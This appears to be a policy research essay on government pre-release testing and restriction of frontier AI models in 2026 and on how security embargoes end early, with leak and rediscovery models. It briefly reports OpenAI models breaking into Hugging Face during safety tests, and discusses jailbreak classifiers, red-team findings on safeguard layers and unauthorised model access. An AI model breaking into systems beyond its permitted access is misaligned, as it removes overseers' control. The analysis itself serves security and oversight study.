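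The work led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It now blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why everyone had to lose access to the model while Anthropic improved them.

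Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the government's concern.

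The Commerce Department also obtained a set of security commitments from Anthropic before dropping its licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published pledges include earlier access for designated government partners, staff to work alongside the evaluators, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and participation in the order's clearinghouse for software flaws. The pledges go further than section 3 because they cover any model that materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, not just hacking. They also let officials test the safeguards as well as the model, which makes the access more useful for fixing flaws.

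### Thirteen days with a customer list

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the officials' request, OpenAI then gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners. AsiaOne reported that about 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them.

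Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that it sent their names. AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. AsiaOne's account fits better with Quartz's (2026) report that OpenAI began its public rollout on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release.

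Quartz also reports that federal agencies were evaluating Sol during those 13 days, so testing and control over customers happened at the same time. The two are separable, since a tester at CAISI can measure a model's hacking skill without knowing who else is using it. Officials might have wanted to vet customers to keep the model from attackers, or to give a head start to the defenders who needed it most. Without the customers' names, an outsider can't tell whether any of them maintained software that other people rely on.

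The request also came before the government's own rules were in place. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) connects it with the order of 2 June, but the agencies had until August to settle the threshold and the framework. Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack without help.

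OpenAI cooperated, but in the same announcement it called the restriction a short-term step. It argued that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with no law behind it. Anthropic, which had just lost its main product for almost three weeks, still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

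The four models of that spring and summer had quite different histories.

| Model | Restriction | Who decided | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Partners only, from 7 April | Anthropic | Never planned; Fable 5 followed on 9 June with heavier safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline for 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then switched it off for all | 9 June, and again on 1 July |
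| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June; some US organisations regained it after approval on 26 June | Anthropic limited it to partners; the government decided when they could have it back | None; selected partners only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers for 13 days, 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request; the administration approved the wider release | 9 July |

Defenders got their longest head start because Anthropic chose to give Glasswing partners Mythos Preview at least nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. The government's directive, by contrast, took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. In October, Anthropic opened this kind of access to more defenders by letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Existing Glasswing members move into one of these levels.

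### A framework the public can't read

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. Just before then, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. On 3 August an official said that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics were secret.

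Companies learned more about the framework than the public did. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it with the Office of the National Cyber Director. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the meeting. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been quite final. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary led the work jointly.

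One detail that became public is that White House advisers told the companies the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. It leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

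Whether the scheme is voluntary is still disputed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it "soft compliance" because she thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The text of the order rules out a licence, which suggests the scheme is voluntary, but Ji's reading fits the events of June better. OpenAI agreed to the government's request for Sol two weeks after seeing the Commerce Department force a rival to withdraw its newest models. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but it almost certainly took that example into account.

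Pressure to publish the framework came from several sources. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it used to assess models and what the restrictions on Anthropic were based on. By early September, federal agencies had been sued over the undisclosed framework, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had also criticised (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

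On 9 September, a group of 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking the government to publish the framework's standards and requirements and explain how its process works. The signatories range from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). They accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions. They want the rest made public partly because Congress is considering laws on the same subject, and partly because the secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

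The signatories are right to treat these parts separately. The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, because a developer that had seen them could train its model to pass or fail, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry officials. Publishing how long a review takes, who can ask for more time, and how the government and the developer choose partners seems much less harmful. While those rules stay secret, outsiders can't check whether a delay like Sol's followed the procedure.

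### The September Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The agreement is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some.

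By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

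None of these commitments creates a testing window, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that no outsider had tried. The signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not one of the six signatories, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear in NIST's announcement.

The accord may help catch problems before a model is finished, which a testing window just before release can't do. The planned controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety tests, fits that description fairly well. An auditor who watches a company's internal work all year could notice such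 a problem months before a government tester received the finished model, provided the company gives the auditor enough access.

It is still unclear whether anyone will enforce this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the commitments legal force. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

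## How do security embargoes end early?

Three things can end an embargo early. An insider may leak the secret, on purpose or by mistake. An outsider may work it out from traces insiders have left in public, such as a patch. Or attackers may already be using the flaw, in which case further secrecy only stops defenders from protecting themselves. A developer that gives outsiders early access to a model runs similar risks and can benefit from knowing which of these causes have ended embargoes in practice.

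Three cases have unusually good public timelines. The oldest involves a flaw in the internet's address system, and the table covers only the last stage of that embargo, when the patches were out but the details were still secret.

| Flaw | Secret from | Planned end | Actual end | Planned length | Actual length | Fixes when secrecy ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw | 8 July 2008 | 6 August 2008 | 21 July 2008 | 29 days | 13 days | Already released |
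| Meltdown and Spectre | 1 June 2017 | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 | 222 days | 216 days | Ready for many products, but not for Spectre on Linux |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 5 days | Under a day | One of two flaws fixed in the kernel; most distributions still preparing packages |

Attackers didn't end any of these embargoes. The first reports of possible attacks on the DNS flaw and Dirty Frag came after the details were public. Intel told Congress it had no evidence of anyone exploiting Meltdown or Spectre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. That lack of evidence is limited reassurance, because a careful attacker may leave few traces.

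### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found by accident that an attacker could corrupt these translations and send people to a false site. TechNewsWorld reported that Kaminsky told Microsoft, Cisco, Apple and other large companies about the flaw. One participant, commenting on CircleID (2008), said the vendors' joint work began with a meeting at Microsoft in March. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July.

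Kaminsky wanted administrators to have about another month to install the patches before a talk on the details at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until then. Edge (2008) recounts in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that they largely ignored this request.

On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess at the flaw. It was close but incomplete, according to natron (2008), who was following events on a security mailing list. A few hours later the security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in conference calls, posted an explanation that filled in the missing parts. Matasano quickly took it down, but natron's news reader had already saved a copy.

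Matasano seems to have leaked the DNS issue by accident. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, first suspected self-promotion, then concluded that a colleague had published a draft meant for August. A Matasano executive apologised and admitted the company had "dropped the ball".

An outsider's guess and an insider's slip together ended the secrecy. Flake's post alone might not have ended it, because readers would not have known whether to believe it or what it was missing.

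According to CircleID's (2008) list of events, attack code was public by 23 July, and possible attacks were reported on 28 July. Edge blames the leak on the attempt to contain the information. This is partly right, since a large coordinated patch and a request not to discuss it were bound to attract guesses. But administrators still had 13 days to install patches while most attackers lacked the details. If Kaminsky had published everything on 8 July, working attack code might have appeared that same week.

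### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are design flaws in processors. Most modern processors save time by starting on work before they know whether a program needs it. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explains that a malicious program could exploit this to read passwords or encryption keys from memory it should not have had access to. The flaws affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM, so the makers of nearly every operating system and cloud service had to develop fixes.

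Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, told the three chip companies about the vulnerabilities on 1 June 2017, TechTarget reported. Project Zero normally publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, so the deadline would have been 30 August. Google extended it to 3 January and then to 9 January, according to a letter from AMD that AppleInsider described. The companies argued that early publication would help attackers write exploits before the fixes were ready.

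Intel took over the coordination and told others in stages. *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2021) describes this from the point of view of a developer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Intel told Microsoft and Apple in August and the Linux companies Red Hat and SUSE in September, but it gave each vendor a separate team and didn't let the vendors talk to each other.

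The kernel's own maintainers were less well informed. The maintainers of its code for Intel-type processors got a partial account of Meltdown in October, and Intel told them about Spectre only on 21 December. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, complained that some kernel developers had heard nothing until 25 October, and then only rumours (Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response* (2018)). Computer makers that buy from Intel heard on 29 November.

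Researchers at Graz University of Technology discovered the flaw independently, finished a working exploit on 3 December and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later, Intel replied that it already knew and brought them into the embargo, telling them what day they could talk about the flaw. Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) reposts this account from The Verge.

None of seven companies that answered questions from Congress about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws had told US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, or CERT/CC before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018). Senators later wrote to 12 companies, and only IBM reported any contact with the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk (2018). Intel had meanwhile warned some Chinese technology firms (Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech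 firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*).

None of these insiders is known to have leaked the secret. Outsiders worked it out from the fixes, which Linux developers had to write largely in public. At the end of October, they posted patches that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The developers could plausibly explain the patches in public as protection against some known, less serious attacks, which they also blocked. In November, a researcher noticed Microsoft making a similar change in a test version of Windows.

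The speed of the work on kernel page-table isolation gave away the embargo. Such a deep change to Linux would ordinarily take years of debate. On 20 December, Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Ten days later Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, merged the patches very late in the development cycle (Corbet, 2017, *Kernel page-table isolation merged*).

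python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), written on New Year's Day by a blogger with a few free hours and no great interest in security, announced that an embargoed flaw affected apparently all modern processors. The blogger inferred this from clues that included redacted code comments, a missing documentation file, the email addresses of Amazon and Google staff on the patches, and the silence of people who would normally write about such things. The blogger guessed the wrong mechanism but was right that the flaw was in hardware and mattered to cloud providers.

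The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on 2 January. Google and the chip companies published the next day, and Google said that growing speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

The embargo lasted 216 of its planned 222 days, but it mostly helped the companies Intel had told first. The Linux maintainers had only 13 of those days to work on Spectre. When the secret came out, they had three competing sets of Spectre patches, all broken, and Gleixner describes ten frantic days before the main targets had protection.

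Kernel developers have since agreed on a formal process with hardware companies that gives full information to the developers who write the fixes. A developer who breaks confidence loses access to the current case and to future ones. Gleixner considers this a highly effective deterrent, and it probably is for insiders, but it can't deter outsiders who learn of a flaw by reading patches.

### Dirty Frag

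Dirty Frag shows how little time such a stranger may need. This pair of Linux kernel flaws lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported both to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the mailing list for the kernel's networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

A fix for the first flaw entered the kernel's public code on 5 May, according to a message from Kim quoted in Schaumann (2026), *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. Kim did not send the details and a working exploit to the private linux-distros list until 7 May. The embargo was to last five days. Kim and the distributions also agreed that Kim would publish everything if a third party published an exploit first, according to Kim's timeline in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026).

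A third party did so that same day. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) describes reading the public fix after another researcher remarked that it resembled Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw from the week before. SiCk recognised what an attacker could do with the flaw, wrote an exploit and published it. SiCk had no contact with anyone on the private list and didn't know that an embargo existed. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into", SiCk told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, 2026). SiCk added that no AI was involved in finding the flaw.

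Some people had assumed that an insider leaked. James (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, thanked SiCk for correcting this and pointed out how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

SiCk's exploit used only one of the two flaws. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim then published both at the request of the distributions' maintainers, although the second had no kernel fix until 10 May. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had patches and temporary protections out by 8 May, while Debian, SUSE, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026). By 11 May Microsoft was seeing a small number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

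Whether to publish the second flaw was a difficult decision. Publication gave attackers a new flaw to exploit three days before a fix existed. But administrators also learned which parts of the kernel to switch off in the meantime, and the maintainers who asked for publication had the most to lose if it went wrong.

The bigger mistake was publishing the fix for the first flaw before sending the distributions the details. The fix had already been public for two days when the five days began, so only what it meant could still be hidden. If the distributions had received the details first, they could have prepared their packages before outsiders could read the fix.

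Some developers would respond by giving up on embargoes. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote in late April of being tempted to do so for any flaw that a researcher finds with a language model, on the assumption that others can easily find it too. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, objected that language models have made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that shorter embargoes don't change this. Dahlman is right that fixing is the bottleneck, but an embargo can help only if the people doing the fixing hear about the flaw first, and the embargoes on Dirty Frag and Spectre both failed at this.

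### How secrecy decays as the list grows

Insider leaks are easier to reason about than clever strangers, because the number of insiders is known. Suppose that n parties share a secret and that each has the same small chance, r, of leaking it on any given day. One party gets through a single day without leaking with probability 1 − r, and through T days with probability (1 − r)^T. When r is small, this is very close to exp(−rT). If the parties leak independently, the chance that none of them leaks is the product of n such terms:

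P(secret lasts T days) = exp(−nrT)

If r = 0.0005, a typical party leaks about once in 2,000 days, or five and a half years. The chance of keeping the secret falls quickly even at this seemingly low rate.

| Days of secrecy | 10 parties | 50 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 84% |
| 14 | 93% | 70% |
| 30 | 86% | 47% |
| 63 | 73% | 21% |

The first two rows match the usual and maximum embargo lengths on linux-distros. The last row is the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to its partners and the public release of Fable 5. The number of parties and the number of days enter the formula in the same way, so doubling either one reduces secrecy by the same amount.

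These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured r. At this rate, ten organisations would have had about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for the 216 days that the Meltdown and Spectre embargo lasted. The companies involved may have been more careful than the formula implies, or they may have been lucky.

Leaks aren't fully independent either. Two partners may use the same careless contractor, and one person's guess may prompt another to confirm it, as Flake's apparently did with Matasano. The daily rate of leaks also tends to rise near the end, when more people are writing announcements. Matasano's leak, for example, was a draft prepared for publication day.

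The formula also omits the risk that an outsider works out the secret from public traces. If the daily chance of that is q, the chance that the secret lasts T days becomes exp(−(nr + q)T). With q at 0.01, ten parties have a 64% chance of keeping a secret for 30 days, and cutting the list to five raises this only to 69%. Once a fix is public, q may be far higher, in which case removing people from the list would leave them unprepared and barely improve secrecy.

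### What can leak from a model under test

Unlike a software flaw, a model can leak in several ways, and they do very different amounts of harm.

The mildest early ending is a leak that the model exists. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post naming Claude Mythos was in an unsecured, searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that early-access customers were already testing the model. *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets* (Ng, 2026) reports that the draft was among nearly 3,000 unpublished items the company had exposed through a badly configured publishing system. As with Matasano, an announcement written in advance got out before its date, this time by 12 days and without a leak from any tester.

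The leak revealed that Mythos existed but didn't give anyone access to it. It didn't affect measurement or repair and had little effect on the partners' head start, although it may have encouraged rivals to hurry. Developers sometimes disclose the same kind of information themselves. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in in July, it revealed that a more capable, unreleased model had been involved, DW reported.

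Leaked test results can be worse, depending on how detailed they are. Ng reports that Mythos scored above existing models in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. An attacker could learn little from such scores beyond roughly what to expect in a few months. Leaked test questions would make later scores less meaningful, because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not.

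A leaked account of how to get past a model's safeguards would undermine the developer's work to repair them. For example, the private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards could see which layer had stopped each attempt. If their notes had reached attackers before OpenAI finished its fixes, the attackers would have known which layers they still had to get past. If the leak instead reveals an unpatched flaw that the model has found in someone's software, defenders lose their head start on fixing it, just as they do when an ordinary embargo ends early.

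Unauthorised use threatens the head start most directly. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Its source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the access came through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the source claimed to have reached other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had found no sign that its own were affected.

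The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cybersecurity, so the partners probably lost little. That was mostly luck, because criminals with the same access would have started on the same day as the defenders and erased their head start. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group even had Mythos before CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting civilian networks.

The case also shows how easy it is to misapply the formula. Anthropic had approved some 50 organisations, and setting n to 50 at the rate above gives a 98% chance of getting through the first day without a leak. But every employee or contractor with a login could leak, as could every vendor that helps run the tests. A fairer value of n for Mythos might have been in the thousands, though with a lower daily rate for each person.

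A developer can cut off an intruder's access to a model by closing the account, whereas the finder of a software flaw cannot take back the details once someone has read them. But the developer has to notice the intrusion first, and in this case the public learned of the access only after two weeks. Closing the account also would not undo anything the intruders had already done with the model, such as finding flaws to use later.

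Stolen weights would be the worst leak, but none of these incidents involved any. The closest came five days after the Mythos draft surfaced, when Anthropic accidentally shipped its coding tool Claude Code with a file that exposed the tool's internal source code, but not the model itself. A thief with the weights could avoid the developer's safeguards and later repairs, just as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. The head start would end as soon as the thief could use the model. Measuring the model would still be useful and might become urgent, because governments would need to know what the thief now had.

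Most outside testers never have the model's weights, so for weight theft, n is only the number of people and companies that can access them. Adding ten testers who use the model through an interface makes unauthorised use more likely but barely raises the risk of theft. That risk would rise a lot if the testers were given a copy of the weights to examine on their own machines.

Partners can also give away part of their head start without leaking anything. If a partner uses an early model to find a hole in an open-source program, the maintainers have to publish the fix, and anyone can then read it, as SiCk did. That ends the head start on that hole, even if the model stays private for months.

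The remedy is to have packages ready before the fix goes public, but that takes time from already overloaded maintainers. The Record reports that HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, paused its own scheme in March because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could fix them. Every flaw that Mythos Preview found adds to that load, since each needs its own fix and its own few days of secrecy.

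## How often do separate parties find the same flaw?

An embargo can also fail without a leak or public patch if somebody else finds the flaw by searching the same code. Three studies from before AI-assisted searching became widespread put the share of flaws found by a second party at about 6% to 13%, and one of them put it at 22% for Android.

The damage depends on who finds the flaw second. A participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a debate on the oss-security mailing list, pointed out that an honest researcher would file a duplicate report, while an attacker would exploit the flaw while the maintainers were still keeping it secret. The studies count only discoveries that someone reported or published, so they miss attackers who find a flaw and stay quiet.

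### Three counts from before AI

In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that two people rarely find the same flaw. If so, reporting a flaw mostly alerts attackers to something they would never have found. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft had credited a reporter for 182 flaws. Ozment checked public reports and wrote to the people credited, and confirmed that 14 of the flaws, or 7.7%, had each been found independently by at least two of those people. This isn't an annual rate, because Microsoft took from 43 days to more than two years to patch those 14. It is also probably too low, because Microsoft may not have credited every second finder.

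Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rarer data for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. A private group they call BUSBY gave them information on 207 of its own exploits, collected over 14 years. They split the 14 years into periods of a year, 90 days or 30 days and measured the share of the secret flaws that other people found and published in each period, removing those flaws before starting the next. The median share was 5.76% for a year, 0.87% for 90 days and zero for 30 days. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the share was 40%.

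The median for 30 days is zero because, in a collection this small, most months pass without a discovery. It doesn't mean that the risk was zero.

The annual figure may also be too low. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else publishes the flaw, using a model in which the risk of discovery is constant. That implies a chance of 1 − exp(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, in any one year, which is more than twice the headline rate from the same report. The gap is probably partly because the lifespan estimate uses only the 127 exploits with a clear status and a known starting date, and partly because the headline rate is a median, which gives little weight to the few years with many discoveries.

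Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger collection of public and vendor records. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it, which in practice means that both reported it before the fix became public. They included only high- and critical-severity flaws, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

| Software | Years | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
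|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected from a first version, in which some of Chrome's "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or two reports from one person. Removing such cases lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues still counted flaws that both Google's system and an outsider had found. That seems right, because an attacker can run the same sort of tool.

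### Why the counts disagree

Ablon and Bogart asked how many of one group's secret flaws became public, whereas Herr and colleagues asked how many flaws were reported to a vendor twice. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry about an adversary holding the same flaw, which this doesn't quite measure. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries as a stand-in for an adversary's and conceded that the assumption was weak.

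The flaws differ too. BUSBY's exploits lose much of their value once the flaw is public, so its researchers have good reason to look where others don't. About 60% of the exploits were for closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs that many people search for flaws to earn rewards, often using fuzzers, which feed a program junk input until it crashes. Severity also matters. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

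Some of the disagreement comes from record-keeping. OpenSSL's low rate is based on two flaws, and its records omit the project's most famous double discovery, Heartbleed, because they credit only one of the finders.

The rates from Herr and colleagues are probably the better guide for partners who search popular software with an early model. Many other people are searching the same programs, and the partners aren't trying to pick flaws that will stay hidden for years.

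### From one flaw to a hundred

Suppose a is the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year, and the risk is the same every day. The chance that it happens within 30 days is

p = 1 − (1 − a)^(30/365)

If a is 5.7%, p is about 0.5%. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone finds at least one of n flaws is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 38% for 100 flaws.

| Rate used | One flaw, 30 days | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
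|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 5% | 38% |
| Ablon and Bogart's lifespan model, 13.5% a year | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| Chrome, 10.8% spread evenly over a year | 0.9% | 9% | 61% |
| Android, 21.9% spread evenly over a year | 2.0% | 18% | 87% |
| Chrome, measured at one month | 6.9% | 51% | over 99% |
| Android, measured at one month | 13.9% | 78% | over 99% |

The last two rows matter most for an embargo. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of second discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Spreading the annual rate evenly over the year therefore understates the risk in the first month about sevenfold. Part of this early peak arises because the count leaves out discoveries made after a patch comes out. But the duplicates in the first month were real, and an embargo is usually in force during that month.

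A large collection of unpatched flaws carries some risk even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year. If 1,000 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were still unpatched, other parties would find about five of them a month at that rate.

The calculation for several flaws assumes that one discovery doesn't make another more likely. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* criticises earlier models for treating discoveries as independent. If discoveries cluster, quiet months are more common than the table implies, but a bad month exposes several flaws.

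### Heartbleed

Heartbleed is the best-known case of two teams finding an old flaw at nearly the same time. Attackers could use the flaw to steal private keys from servers running OpenSSL, an encryption library that protected as much as two thirds of web traffic in 2014. Virus Bulletin's *A week of Heartbleed* (2014) dates the faulty code to March 2012.

Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on or before 21 March 2014, and Google told OpenSSL on 1 April. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently late on 3 April, California time. These dates come from a Sydney Morning Herald investigation, which bennyboy64 summarised in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*. In *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, Solar Designer (2014) used the registration record to show that Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com on 5 April.

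Meanwhile, a few companies had learned of Heartbleed privately. A friend told an engineer at CloudFlare, which delivers web pages for other sites, but only after setting up a secure channel and a non-disclosure agreement. Information Security Buzz reported that Facebook and Akamai also patched their services before the announcement. Cisco, Juniper, Amazon Web Services, Twitter and Yahoo got no warning, according to bennyboy64 in *Heartbleed Sparks 'Responsible' Disclosure Debate*. Red Hat alerted several other operating system makers in the early hours of 7 April, a few hours before the public learned of the flaw.

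The second discovery helped end the secrecy. Finland's cybersecurity agency warned OpenSSL about the flaw shortly before the announcement, and *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret* cites a Wall Street Journal report that this warning forced the disclosure. Nobody at OpenSSL knew who had told the agency, so the project could no longer count on the flaw staying secret.

Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reported that critics called Google selfish for waiting to tell OpenSSL and for keeping the flaw from rivals such as Yahoo. The complaint about waiting is the stronger one. Google found the flaw at least 13 days before Codenomicon, but OpenSSL's programmers, who had to write the official fix, knew about it for only the last two of those days. If Codenomicon had been a criminal group, Google's early discovery would have protected little besides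 its own systems.

Someone may have found the flaw earlier. Virus Bulletin notes that Bloomberg quoted two anonymous sources who said the US National Security Agency already knew about it, but the agency denied this.

### Why discoveries bunch together

At 5.7% a year, the chance of a second finder within 13 days is about 0.2%. Heartbleed therefore looks like a rare coincidence, but a few of these will turn up among thousands of flaws, and people remember them.

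Flaws with three or more finders provide better evidence of bunching. In the data from Herr and colleagues, about 20% of the Chrome flaws that had a second finder also had a third. For Firefox and Android the share was about 30%, and one flaw in the collection had 11 duplicate reports. If every flaw in a program had been equally easy to find, and people had found them independently, the shares would have been about 6% for Chrome, 7% for Firefox and 12% for Android. Some flaws were evidently much more likely than others to be found by several people, though some may have had more finders because they went unpatched for longer.

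Ozment suggests several reasons why separate parties find the same flaw. People use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters most for security may be small, so everyone searches the same few files. People also look for more examples of a newly discovered type of flaw, and for flaws in a new type of target. For example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October 2004, after others had shown that such code was worth searching.

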